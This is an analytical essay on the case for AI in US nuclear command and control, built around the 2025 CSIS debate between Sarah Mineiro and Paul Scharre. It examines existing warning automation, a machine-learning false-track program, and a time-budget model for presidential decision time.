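# The case for using AI in nuclear command and control: existing uses, decision time and readiness modelling

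## How nuclear command works and what is claimed for AI in it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, facilities, procedures and people that a leader uses to direct nuclear forces. In the United States it links the president to intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos, missiles aboard submarines, and bombers. The system last had a significant upgrade in the 1980s, according to Cortino and Murphy's *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026), and the Pentagon is now replacing large parts of it. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that sustaining and modernising the system will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

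The rebuilding brings new software along with new equipment, which has raised the question of how much artificial intelligence to include. Few people in the American debate want a computer to decide on a launch, but there is disagreement about AI's role in the steps before that decision. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staff member, briefly argued for a large role at the *PONI Live Debate* (2025), a public event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

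### The system and its two layers

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) put the number of systems in US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) at 204, on the ground, in the air and in space; the update eight months later put it at 250. They include warning satellites and radars, command posts in buildings and aircraft, undersea cables, ordinary telephone lines and the radio receivers on submarines. The Pentagon assigns NC3 five functions: monitoring the situation, planning for the use of nuclear weapons, supporting decisions about their use, directing the forces after a decision, and managing those forces through training and maintenance.

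Most of these systems belong to a layer of sensing and communications that runs all the time and also serves conventional forces. Officials call a smaller set the thin line, which Mineiro says must keep working through an initial strike and the counterstrike. Edelman (2026) explains in *The Three-Body Problem* that such a line is necessary because Russia and China know where the fixed alternatives to the Pentagon's command centre are, and would probably destroy them in any attempt to cut off the American leadership. The line's survival therefore depends heavily on aircraft. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can serve as a flying command centre for the president, while the E-6B, a converted 707, relays orders to submarines and can also launch ICBMs.

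The distinction matters for AI, although people on both sides often overlook it. A program that needs a distant data centre and a fast connection could help the everyday layer a good deal but be useless on the thin line.

Both layers must meet the always/never requirement that nuclear weapons always be usable on a valid order and never be used without one. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, matches the two halves to the military terms positive control and negative control. The two halves conflict because each lock or code that makes an unauthorised launch harder can also fail when a valid order arrives. Software that interprets warning data faces the same trade-off, since tuning it to miss no attack tends to produce more false alarms.

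The military enforces the requirement partly through certification, a formal process to ensure that a component works exactly as intended and adds no ambiguity or error to the chain of command. The main warning satellites are certified. Hays asks how anyone could give the same assurance once machine-learning tools help merge the data or advise on the decision, and he does not think there is an answer yet.

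### From a warning to an order

The first warning of a missile attack normally comes from satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's engine during the first phase of flight. Ground radars then track the missile. A system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment combines satellite and radar data with other data, including readings from sensors that detect nuclear explosions, to determine whether an attack on North America or on American forces or allies is under way. It draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. This practice, called dual phenomenology, is meant to keep a fault in one kind of sensor from being mistaken for an attack.

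During the Cold War, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) assessed warnings of attack, and a different command controlled the forces that would respond. Hays says this separation was deliberate and meant to reduce the risk of an automatic or accidental launch. NORAD still receives the warning data, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) is responsible for the nuclear forces.

If sensors indicate an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces, the president may ask military advisers for their views but needs nobody's agreement, and the advisers must then transmit and implement the order. The president gives the order by speaking, not by pressing a button, and officers pass it down the hierarchy, according to *ChatNC3*, a Breaking Defense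 news report on the CSIS debate. STRATCOM's operations centre in Nebraska can send it on to silos, bombers and submarines as an Emergency Action Message. The message can travel by land line, protected satellite, relay aircraft or, for submerged submarines, very-low-frequency radio, in case some of these routes fail. Crews must be able to tell that the message is authentic before they act on it.

This chain carries information up and authority down. Proponents mostly want to use AI on the way up, to detect, sort and present data. As an exception, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) also describes a use for AI in finding open routes for command messages while an enemy is attacking the network. Software would then help transmit orders on the way down, but it would not determine their content.

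### What counts as AI

People in this debate use "AI" for at least three kinds of software, and the differences between them decide several of the arguments.

Automation follows rules that people have written. An example is a program that raises an alert whenever a heat source exceeds a set brightness and moves like a missile. The same input produces the same output, and engineers can find the cause of a mistake by reading the code.

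Engineers train a machine learning program with examples instead of writing down what a missile's exhaust looks like. They give it many recordings, some of missiles and some of other bright objects, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit. The program can pick up patterns that nobody thought to specify. But a good test score is evidence of how it handles data like the test data, and much weaker evidence of how it handles anything unfamiliar. It is also very hard to work out why a deep learning program, which uses a neural network with many layers, gave a particular answer.

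A language model is a machine-learning system trained on text. It can answer questions, summarise reports or play the part of a foreign leader in a simulation. Its output is open-ended, so checking it is harder than checking whether a program correctly labelled a launch.

Automation can be unsafe even when people wrote its rules. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who opposed Mineiro in the debate, accepted that rule-based software can behave unpredictably, and gave the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as his example. He argued that rule-based software is distinctive because investigators can explain its failures later. He added that very complicated rule-based systems can also become too hard for their operators to understand.

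Mineiro took her definition of AI from federal law, the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024). That chapter defines AI as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. The system takes in data from machines and people, builds a model of its surroundings through automated analysis, and uses the model to produce options for information or action. The definition does not require a system to learn, and the chapter defines machine learning separately, as one application of AI.

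On a plain reading, a radar program that uses hand-written equations to estimate a missile's path and predict where it will land meets this definition. Some specialists use the term "AI" just as broadly. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe missile early warning as relying on "rule-based AI". Anyone who accepts the statutory definition therefore has strong grounds to accept that AI is already in NC3. Yet Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. Shanahan and Mineiro can hardly both be right if they mean the same thing by "AI", and Shanahan seems to mean newer, learning systems.

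An argument about AI goes wrong when it starts with one meaning of the term and ends with another. Decades of using rule-based tracking software provide little evidence of how a neural network would classify an attack unlike any in its training data, and even less of how a language model would. The broad statutory definition is also a problem for critics, because a ban based on it could remove software that warning centres have long depended on. Mineiro acknowledged the difficulty, joking that the hundred or so people in the room probably had two hundred definitions of AI. She said that to her it meant finding and classifying patterns in very large amounts of data.

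### Mineiro's argument and Scharre's reply

The debate took place on 24 January 2025. The motion was that the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in NC3. Each speaker had eight minutes to open and four for rebuttal, then took questions from Chris Andrews of the National Defense University and from the audience, and closed in about a minute. Mineiro spoke for the motion, and warned at the outset that she was probably exaggerating a little for the purposes of debate. Her case has three premises:

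1. AI tools are already in use throughout almost all of NC3, in both hardware and software.
2. AI can widen a leader's decision space, the time, information and options open to them, by processing warning data faster during the half hour or less that an ICBM attack would allow.
3. AI can improve the modelling, war gaming, exercises and force planning that keep nuclear forces and their planners ready.

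From these she concluded that AI is appropriate across just about the whole system.

The existing uses of AI mainly answer the objection that AI and NC3 can never mix, and only for the kinds of software now in place. They are not a reason to add more. The benefits come from the claims about decision space and readiness, and either claim could be true without the other. For example, AI might prove valuable to planners in peacetime and still save a president no useful time. The argument also needs a premise that Mineiro did not list, that the errors and confusion AI might add would not outweigh what it contributes. Most of Scharre's reply challenged that premise.

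She made two exceptions. She opened by excluding automated authority to release nuclear weapons "with humans not on the loop". Specialists usually take "on the loop" to mean that a person supervises a system and can step in, which is a weaker requirement than the official American commitment to a human "in the loop". Her later remarks were stricter, insisting that the use of a nuclear weapon remains a human judgment that AI cannot replace. In her rebuttal she also ruled out what she called co-generation, in which AI would help compose the American response to an attack.

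That second exception is hard to reconcile with the readiness claim. Mineiro wanted AI to help planners think about how the United States would use a nuclear weapon, and a president in a crisis chooses largely among options that planners have prepared. If AI shapes those plans in peacetime, some of its influence reaches the response even if officials exclude it during the crisis. The exception is clearest as a rule about timing, under which no machine drafts options while missiles are in flight.

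Scharre argued that the United States should not use a technology that is unreliable, and that its makers do not fully understand, to inform nuclear decisions. Machine-learning systems do badly when events fall outside their training data, and there is no data on nuclear war. A system could therefore perform well for years, earn its operators' trust and then fail in the first real crisis. Adversaries could also deceive it or corrupt its training data. Keeping a person in the loop would not solve these problems if that person had come to defer to the machine. Accuracy of 80 or 90 percent does not meet an always/never requirement, though it may be fine in many fields. Scharre did not object to using AI for simple, repeatable tasks that engineers can test in peacetime, such as landing aircraft or designing chips. Models have improved quickly since he spoke, which weakens the general complaint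 about reliability, but they still have no data on nuclear war to learn from.

By the end of the debate, Scharre and Mineiro disagreed less than the motion suggested. Scharre endorsed Mineiro's view that machines and humans should each do what they do best, and he called it sensible to use computer vision, software that interprets images, to find an adversary's mobile missile launchers. Mineiro said that AI becomes less effective and less appropriate as the process nears a decision on a counterstrike. She conceded that training data can carry biases and that, if AI had contributed to the information given to a leader and something went wrong, one could not always trace who was responsible.

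Mineiro and Scharre had not settled the uses in between, where leaders rely on software to determine what an apparent attack consists of. Mineiro wanted AI to classify the incoming objects and calculate their flight paths. Scharre distrusted basing a decision on any information that might look different in a crisis, and he singled out AI that claimed to predict a surprise attack as a terrible application. His test separates these uses better than either speaker did. Missiles obey the same physics in peace and war, and test launches provide real examples, so engineers can check a flight-path calculation fairly well, though not against every decoy or act of jamming that a war might bring. They have no similar way to check a program's judgment that a launch is the beginning of a war.

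Gen. Anthony Cotton, who led STRATCOM at the time, told Congress two months later that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while people kept authority. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation goes further than Mineiro. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he would have commanders run proposed strikes through a model that estimates the enemy's likely reactions and use the result as one input among several. Hays cites Herbert Lin's *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021) in warning that the move from analog to digital equipment opens new weaknesses in NC3. Lt. Gen. John Shanahan, now retired, sees clear value in AI for warhead design and weapon safety, but he worries that AI in ordinary intelligence work, including language models, will influence what leaders believe in a crisis without their knowing that it was involved.

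## Where AI is already used

Mineiro called her first premise, that AI is already used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), a "blanket fact". At the CSIS debate she listed chip design, signal and image processing, the analysis behind missile warning, the integrated warning and attack assessment system, and modern sensing satellites, but she named no programme or contract. Public documents confirm only some of these uses. Much of NC3 is secret, so Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, may well know of systems that outsiders cannot check.

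The table gives the public position in December 2026. "Fielded" means that people use the software in operations, and "asserted" means that an official or expert has said so without identifying a system.

| Layer | What goes in | What the software does | What comes out | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | A specification for the chip | Searches for good circuit layouts | A design for engineers to test | Normal in industry, only asserted for NC3 |
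| Signal and image processing | Intercepted signals, sensor readings, satellite pictures | Removes noise, finds and labels objects | Detections for analysts | Fielded, much of it in intelligence work |
| Warning satellites and radars | Infrared and radar readings | Joins readings into tracks, calculates flight paths | Possible launches for operators to judge | Fielded as automation; machine learning developed but not shown in service |
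| Integrated warning and attack assessment | Reports from several kinds of sensor | Merges the reports | One account of a possible attack | Fielded as automation |
| Fusion of sensor data with intelligence | Radar, imagery, video, classified reports | Finds connections, names the likely source of a threat | Scored alerts for people and machines | Planned |
| Communications routing | The condition of each available link | Looks for a fast and secure path | A route for a message | Proposed by officers |
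| Cyber defence | Records of network activity | Looks for unusual patterns | Alerts | Under way, with no named programme |

### Automation came first

Most of the software in use comes from a tradition much older than the present debate. In 1958 the US Air Force began operating the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, whose computers combined radar returns into tracks of approaching bombers. Radars for ballistic missile warning followed in 1960, with computers that predicted where a missile would land. In 1970 the Air Force began launching Defense Support Program satellites, which detected the missile launches themselves, and the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) later improved on them. Engineers wrote the rules for these systems, and officers judged the results.

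In April 2025, Space Systems Command, which buys satellites and ground equipment for the US Space Force, accepted new mobile ground stations for missile warning that replaced systems from the 1960s (Space Systems Command, 2025).

The division of work between people and machines has changed less than the equipment. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls the existing warning systems semi-automated and notes that they still rely on people to interpret the data and assess the threat. The Air Force used nearly the same word in the 1950s. The impact predictions of 1960 probably met Mineiro's broad legal definition of AI, so under that definition, recent progress in machine learning does not strengthen her premise.

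### Chips, signals and images

Chip design is the least disputed item on Mineiro's list, and Scharre accepted it. Design software tries a great many circuit layouts and scores them on qualities such as speed, size and power use. Engineers then simulate and test the best ones before manufacture. Nobody has said publicly which NC3 processors, if any, were designed this way.

Much of the nuclear command and control network is unlikely to contain chips designed with AI, because the equipment is old. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a workshop where participants with government experience described many existing military systems as extremely outdated. Even when AI is used to design a new processor, its work ends before the chip is installed. The chip then follows its instructions like any other,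 and engineers can test it in the same way.

Signal and image processing is well established, though much of it happens in intelligence work that informs NC3 from outside. The workshop's background paper says American commands have for years used narrow AI tools, built for single tasks, to process signals intelligence and early-warning data. Mishra and Reiner give a longer list of what they call historical uses in NC3, including software that monitors satellite images for mobile launchers and submarines, language tools that search diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension, and programs that predict equipment failures.

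Their evidence is thinner than the label "historical" suggests. They write that language tools "could be and often are" used in this way, which leaves the extent of actual use unclear. Their discussion of forecasting threats mostly covers what such tools can or would do. One of their examples of machine learning is Army laboratory research on algorithms for constrained environments, which is quite different from use in a nuclear warning centre.

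Pathfinder, a modern data-fusion tool, is a firmer case. NORAD, a command responsible for nuclear warning, uses it to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that used to sit in separate systems. Operators get a single picture in which they can assess threats faster. Mishra and Reiner do not show that Pathfinder's output enters the certified assessment of a missile attack, which would be a bigger step.

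Mineiro's broadest claim was that modern sensing satellites use AI at every level of the OSI model, a standard description of a network as seven layers, from the physical signal up to the programs people use. She gave no example to support this.

### The software for discarding false missile tracks

The best-documented attempt to put machine learning into American missile warning is a program called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. Infrared satellites pick up heat from many things besides missiles. Ground software joins successive detections into a track, and an operator decides whether the track is a missile. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an official Space Force account, reports that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and face about 1,200 false alarms for every real event.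 John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which is developing the program, told the defence technology publication C4ISRNET in January 2024 that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

The developers trained the program on archived tracks, both real and false. When a new track appears, the program examines dozens of features, such as motion, speed and altitude, and classifies it as real or false in real time. In a study with more than 100,000 tracks, the program cut false tracks by 80 percent and discarded no real events. If it did as well in service, the 1,200 false alarms for each real event would fall to 240. Sodders does not say how many of the tracks in the study were real, so the result is weak evidence of how often the program might miss a real event.

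The two accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the program rejects. Sodders describes a large reduction in the false events presented to operators, which implies that operators would never see some tracks. Stengel said the program would still show the operator a doubtful track, with a warning that it did not look like a real missile. An operator who sees the track can overrule the program, so "human in the loop" describes that design well. The phrase describes a design that removes tracks rather poorly, because operators cannot overrule a rejection they never see.

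It is unclear whether anyone now uses the program. The idea won $3 million of its $5.4 million budget in an internal Space Force competition in 2022. The Space Force expected to accept the software for operations by the end of March 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reported that it would start work at SBIRS ground stations during 2025. No announcement of its acceptance appears to have followed. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, an undated company page, calls the program a "concept" and puts the reduction in false missile tracks at 70 percent instead of 80. Agahi, writing in November 2026, describes the project only as it stood in 2024.

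The Space Force announced other improvements to missile warning in this period. In September 2025 a warning squadron in Colorado accepted new software for processing satellite data, part of a programme called Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE). Space Operations Command (2025) said the software would improve accuracy, speed and cyber defence and make the connection with the sensors more automated, but did not mention AI or machine learning. In April 2025 Space Systems Command had awarded SciTec a $259 million contract for further ground processing within FORGE.

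The false-track program may be running inside one of these systems without publicity, or the move to new ground software may have made it obsolete. On present evidence, it was funded and developed, but its operational use is unconfirmed.

Mineiro said that the certified systems for integrated warning and attack assessment all use AI to analyse data and pass it on. A Federation of American Scientists report supports a narrower claim, that the United States uses "classic AI", meaning programmed rules, to combine data from several command centres for early warning. There is no comparable public evidence that the certified systems use machine learning.

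### The Defense Innovation Unit's plan to fuse warning and intelligence

A newer project would do much more than sort tracks. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies to propose software that could combine live video, satellite imagery, radar data, location data and classified intelligence reports. The call, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, says existing tools have trouble telling closely spaced objects apart and keeping their models of threats up to date.

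The software would link observations from different sources, classify what they show and attribute events to a particular actor or weapon. It would also update its models of how weapons perform with new data. Users would have to see results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Each output would need a confidence score, a record of where the data came from and reasoning that people could follow. Vendors would also have to give the government enough documentation to evaluate their models and training data. In principle, these conditions address some common objections to machine learning.

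Other parts of the request are more ambitious. The office wants to find "predictive threat behaviors" that human analysts cannot detect. It wants one stream of output for people and another that goes directly to other machines to drive automated command-and-control processes. The alerts should support an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or a fully automated workflow.

*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as an aid to missile defence, where operators must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. The project description does not mention nuclear weapons or NC3, and none of this shows that the Pentagon is automating nuclear command. Agahi includes the project in the nuclear discussion because the same kinds of data also inform nuclear warning. The connection is reasonable, since the everyday layer of sensors serves both conventional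 and nuclear forces, and a picture that one headquarters builds for missile defence could easily reach officers advising on a nuclear response.

The project is still a plan. Companies had until 24 September 2026 to respond, and the Pentagon has not announced a winner. The software would run in the cloud, so the thin line could hardly depend on it.

### Routing messages and defending networks

Officers mostly describe AI in communications as a future use. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports a panel at which Maj. Gen. Ty Neuman, the head of plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, said how he would "envision" using it. An order from the president may have many possible routes to a bomber or a missile crew, and an enemy may have compromised some of them. Neuman argued that a human operator could not work out which route was fastest and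 safest, so AI would have to do it. He also admitted that if someone had corrupted the data, nobody could tell whether the output was sound, and gave this as the reason to keep a person in the loop. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if the operator cannot judge the routes unaided, it is unclear how the operator would check the AI's choice.

The report also describes other possible uses of AI that workshop participants suggested, such as verifying a sender's identity or keeping forces working when communications fail.

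Cyber defence has moved further. A program can learn a network's normal activity and alert staff to departures from it, much as banks screen card payments. Col. Ryan Rose of Space Systems Command told the same panel that trends in cybersecurity data could be useful to decision-makers. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) cites cybersecurity as an area where the Pentagon is still bringing AI into NC3, but it names no system, so the extent of the work is unknown.

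In October 2024 Gen. Cotton described a use that was not on Mineiro's list, saying that STRATCOM was developing AI-enabled tools to help leaders make decisions in complex situations with little time. A month later he said AI could save time on tasks such as handling intelligence products and tracking the status of his forces. These tools are closer to the president than anything else in the inventory and, according to public evidence, are in development.

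### How outside assessments compare

The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation founded by Manhattan Project scientists, held its workshop in February 2025 with thirty participants from government, research institutes and funding bodies. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the workshop. Participants broadly agreed that AI was already part of NC3, mainly in early warning and signal processing. This is useful support for Mineiro because, given the sponsor, participants had little reason to exaggerate how ordinary AI had become in nuclear systems.

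However, the report supports less than she claimed. It says that the United States is "likely exploring" machine learning for nuclear forces, which is a guess about plans, and that it is unclear whether officials are considering generative AI. It also finds much of the American system too old to run AI in operations any time soon. The background paper says that AI in this context generally means machine learning, and that commands have used AI in early warning for years. A reader could take these two statements as evidence of long experience with machine learning, but the main report says the present uses rely on programmed rules.

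In its 2025 statement to Congress, which Mishra and Reiner quote, STRATCOM refers to opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI and machine learning in the nuclear systems architecture. This fits the cautious reading that machine learning is not already used throughout almost all of NC3, since there would then be no such gap. The statement also shows some desire to close the gap, which is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's finding that no nuclear state even intended to integrate AI directly.

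By June 2026, according to Scharre and Depp, nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. This is consistent with the claim that some AI is already in place, but it counts against the idea that wider use is already happening and critics are too late.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of the links between nuclear weapons and AI that used the phrase "automation but not autonomy" to describe how nuclear command systems have worked for several decades. Mineiro could accept this description, since she never claimed that the systems act on their own. The commentary also argues that armed forces feel little need for AI here because nuclear plans mostly concern large targets chosen in advance, whereas conventional war requires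 them to find, strike and reassess thousands of moving targets. This argument is persuasive about targeting but less so about warning, where operators have a very good reason to want help with thousands of doubtful tracks a month.

The evidence shows that Mineiro's premise is true for rule-based automation in warning and assessment, and plausible for some of the surrounding work. If AI means software that learns, the public record cannot support the phrase "almost the entire stack".

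### From present use to wider use

Even if machine learning were already used in every layer of nuclear command and control, it would still matter what the software did there. Scharre made this point in response to the example of chip design. He distinguished tools involved in decisions from tools used elsewhere in the nuclear enterprise, and said it would be silly to insist on some archaic way of designing a processor. An engineer can check a finished chip against its specification in peacetime, and an enemy's behaviour does not change the result, but nobody has a specification for the correct response to an ambiguous warning.

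Mineiro did not return to the chips. Her nearest answer was that the choice is not binary, because planners must balance many factors and would use different tools at different stages. Her point about stages can lead to a stronger objection to Scharre. Information reaches the president through a series of steps, each depending on the one before. A program that removes false tracks gives the president no advice, but it affects what the president hears, so it is difficult to say which side of Scharre's line it falls on. According to the workshop's background paper, AI may also "blend by default" into core systems as ordinary computing comes to depend on it, and officials who wanted to respect a boundary might then have trouble finding it.

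This is a good objection to any rule that divides NC3 neatly into decisions and everything else, but it gives much weaker support to expanding the use of AI. Uses at the two ends of the chain can differ greatly even without a sharp line between them, and Mineiro accepted this when she said that AI becomes less appropriate as a counterstrike approaches. If influence on the decision passes along the whole chain, proponents also cannot call a tool harmless merely because it is far from the president.

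The line Scharre drew was less crude than the chip example suggests, because he also objected to using AI to supply information that might look different in a crisis. By that standard, experience with one tool supports another only to the extent that the two face similar conditions. Stengel said that the company must add each new or modified weapon to the false-track program's training scenarios. The program's past success is therefore decent evidence about familiar missiles and much poorer evidence about a weapon that first appears in the attack itself. Message routing has a related problem, since exercises can only approximate the damage an enemy would do to the network.

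A record of how existing tools have performed would be a better argument for using AI than their existence. It would cover how often they missed real events, how often operators overruled them and what happened when a sensor failed. The workshop's background paper calls this kind of knowledge a fundamental step towards sound policy, but little of it is public. There is one trial of the false-track program, and the published figures for the reduction differ.

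The workshop participants also knew of no official process for judging proposals to add AI to NC3, or for comparing them with changes that need no AI, such as a change in doctrine. They still expected AI to spread gradually. Without such a process, precedent can easily take its place, because each new tool looks like a small step from the last. For example, it is easy to approve the false-track program when it only labels doubtful tracks. Having it hide the lowest-scoring tracks might later seem a minor change, since operators had been dismissing them anyway, but operators would then lose the chance to catch its mistakes.

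## The half hour after a missile launch and the minutes AI could save

Mineiro's second premise, that AI can widen a leader's decision space, depends largely on how much time AI could save. At the CSIS debate, she said an ICBM attack allows about 25 to 30 minutes, with very little flexibility. Public accounts of how an attack would unfold are detailed enough to estimate roughly how much of that time faster software could save. The estimate depends on how the time is now used and on why the president would have to decide within it at all.

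### From launch to the last moment for a reply

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes what would happen if Russia fired ICBMs at American missile silos without warning. It draws partly on interviews with Gen. Robert Kehler, a former commander of STRATCOM, and Greg Weaver, who worked on nuclear strategy for the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Satellites would detect the launch almost at once, and ground stations would alert NORAD, STRATCOM and the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon post that would also issue any launch order. Warning teams would then report how confident they were that an attack was under way. In a fictional scene based on public information, *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) gives an operator less than two minutes to make this first report.

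The president could learn of the launch within minutes. Officials normally add people to the conference call in order of rank, starting with the most junior, but in a massive surprise attack they would probably bring in the president immediately. While the White House Military Office connected the secure line, guards might be moving the president to a bunker, an aircraft or a car.

Ground radars would pick up the missiles about ten minutes after launch, depending on where they came from, and complete the two-sensor check. Knight-Boyle points out that a president under this pressure might order a strike before the radar data arrived.

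Once the president wanted to discuss nuclear options, the Pentagon centre would open a formal nuclear decision conference. The STRATCOM commander would probably brief the president on a book of prepared strikes. Planners simplified the book after Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense for a quick choice, and a former military aide has compared the result to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president could pick an option, ask for a new one or wait. Anyone giving an order as president would have to prove their identity with a code.

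The command centre could send the order in about a minute. Launch crews would check its codes, target the missiles and turn their keys, and the first ICBMs could leave two minutes after the order arrived. Submarine missiles would need about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall either kind after launch.

On these figures, the order to launch the silo missiles would have to come within about 27 minutes of the Russian launch to save them. Falcone and colleagues allow at least five minutes for the launch sequence, which moves the deadline to minute 25. Neither figure allows time for a dropped call. The slower submarine missiles do not bring the deadline forward, because an attack on silos would not destroy submarines at sea.

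### Why the estimates run from thirty minutes to none

Published figures for the time available vary widely, mostly because they measure different intervals. Mineiro's 25 to 30 minutes is roughly the flight time of an ICBM. AI Frontiers puts the time to verify an attack and weigh a response at 15 to 30 minutes. The ends of that range match the Congressional Research Service's flight times of about 30 minutes for missiles from Russian territory and about 15 minutes for missiles from submarines closer to American shores.

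Other estimates subtract the time that some of the steps take. An issue brief from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) subtracts the time American missiles need to launch, which it estimates at two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles. That leaves 18 to 28 minutes for everyone from the warning crews to the president, who gets at most 12. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than 10 minutes for the president. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* leaves two or three minutes at best, after allowing time to establish that the attack is real. *Launch Under Attack*, by Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in War on the Rocks, gives at most 20 minutes for land-based missiles and as little as zero for missiles from a nearby submarine.

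Mineiro's figure and Lewis's differ because they use different definitions. But estimates of the time the president alone would have to decide during an ICBM attack still range from two minutes to 20. Ronald Reagan remembered it as six. The disagreement is about how long it takes to confirm an attack and brief the president. Outsiders cannot settle it because no such attack has happened and the records of exercises are mostly secret.

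### A time budget

A short formula separates the steps:

D = F − (s + a + c + x)

D is decision time, the minutes a leader has to choose before an option disappears. F is the missile's flight time. The terms in brackets are the minutes spent on detection (s), assessment (a), conferring and briefing (c), and transmitting the order and launching (x).

For a Russian ICBM, F is about 30. Satellites detect the launch within a minute, so s is 1. If assessment lasts until staff have compared the first radar readings with the satellite data at minute 11, a is 10. Sending the order and launching take 3. Nobody has published a firm figure for c, and the 7 minutes used here is an assumption that brings the result just under the Congressional Research Service's ten:

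D = 30 − (1 + 10 + 7 + 3) = 9 minutes

If AI halved the assessment time, D would rise by more than half, to 14 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for other weapons, also using illustrative values.

| Attack | F | s | a | c | x | D now | D if AI halves a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM | 30 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Submarine missile, same procedure | 15 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 3 | −6 | −1 |
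| Submarine missile, hurried procedure | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Hypersonic glider that sensors detect late | 30 | 15 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

A negative result means the warheads would land before the staff had finished. The ICBM procedure is therefore too slow against a submarine close to shore, even with AI's help. Officials would have to hurry, and radars would probably detect the missiles sooner because they start nearer. Using the figures for a hurried procedure, AI doubles the president's time, but only from two minutes to four.

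A rocket lifts a hypersonic glider, which then separates and can change course on its way to the target. AI Frontiers notes that gliders are not much faster than ICBMs but can get much closer before anyone detects them, which cuts the time for a decision to under ten minutes. The table shows this late detection as a large s, which halving the assessment time does not reduce.

Assuming late detection may overstate the problem, since infrared satellites should see the rocket that lifts the glider. If so, s would be as short as for an ICBM, but a would be longer because officers would be waiting for radar and, as Knight-Boyle expects, unable to predict the glider's target. Faster software would help little with that prediction, because the glider can still turn and its path so far is poor evidence of where it will go.

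### The steps that AI can shorten

The five-minute saving in the ICBM example is a generous estimate. Most of the ten minutes for assessment is spent waiting for the missiles to come within range of the radars, and AI cannot shorten that wait. It could speed up the comparison of satellite and radar data that follows, but that step might take only a minute or so. To save the full five minutes, officials would have to accept an assessment based on satellite data alone, without checking it against a second kind of sensor. That might be reasonable if the software were accurate enough, but whether it is accurate enough is a harder question than whether it is fast enough.

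The formula also treats the steps as sequential, although in practice they overlap. A president who joined the call at minute four could discuss the options while everyone waited for the radars. Faster analysis adds to decision time only when other people are waiting for its results.

AI could save less time on the other terms. Physics sets the flight time. Satellites already detect launches in seconds, so better detection would matter mainly for weapons they now miss. Transmission takes about a minute when the network is intact. Maj. Gen. Neuman's proposal for AI to choose the route of an order could help if an attack had damaged the network and transmission took five minutes instead. Launch crews spend two minutes checking codes and turning keys, but these steps exist to prevent an unauthorised launch, so software should not remove them.

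AI looks more promising for conferring and briefing, because software could prepare a clear summary of the attack and the options before the president joined the call. But some of the delay comes from difficulty reaching advisers. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* reports that in exercises and in real alerts over North Korean missiles, key advisers were often not notified in time, and sometimes none of them joined. Better telephone systems and more frequent drills might save as much time there as AI would.

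Presidents also have little practice. Adm. James Winnefeld, who commanded NORAD and later became vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thinks any president will probably lack a deep understanding of the system behind the decision. An adviser would have to explain the options' consequences, including the likely casualties, the fallout over neighbouring countries and the enemy's probable reaction. Software can prepare the figures, but the president still has to understand them.

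### The proponents' case

The proponents' argument works even if AI saves little time. Mineiro said that people facing such a choice deserve every second they can get to consider the incoming attack and think through their response. If Lewis is right that the president has two or three minutes, two more would almost double the time.

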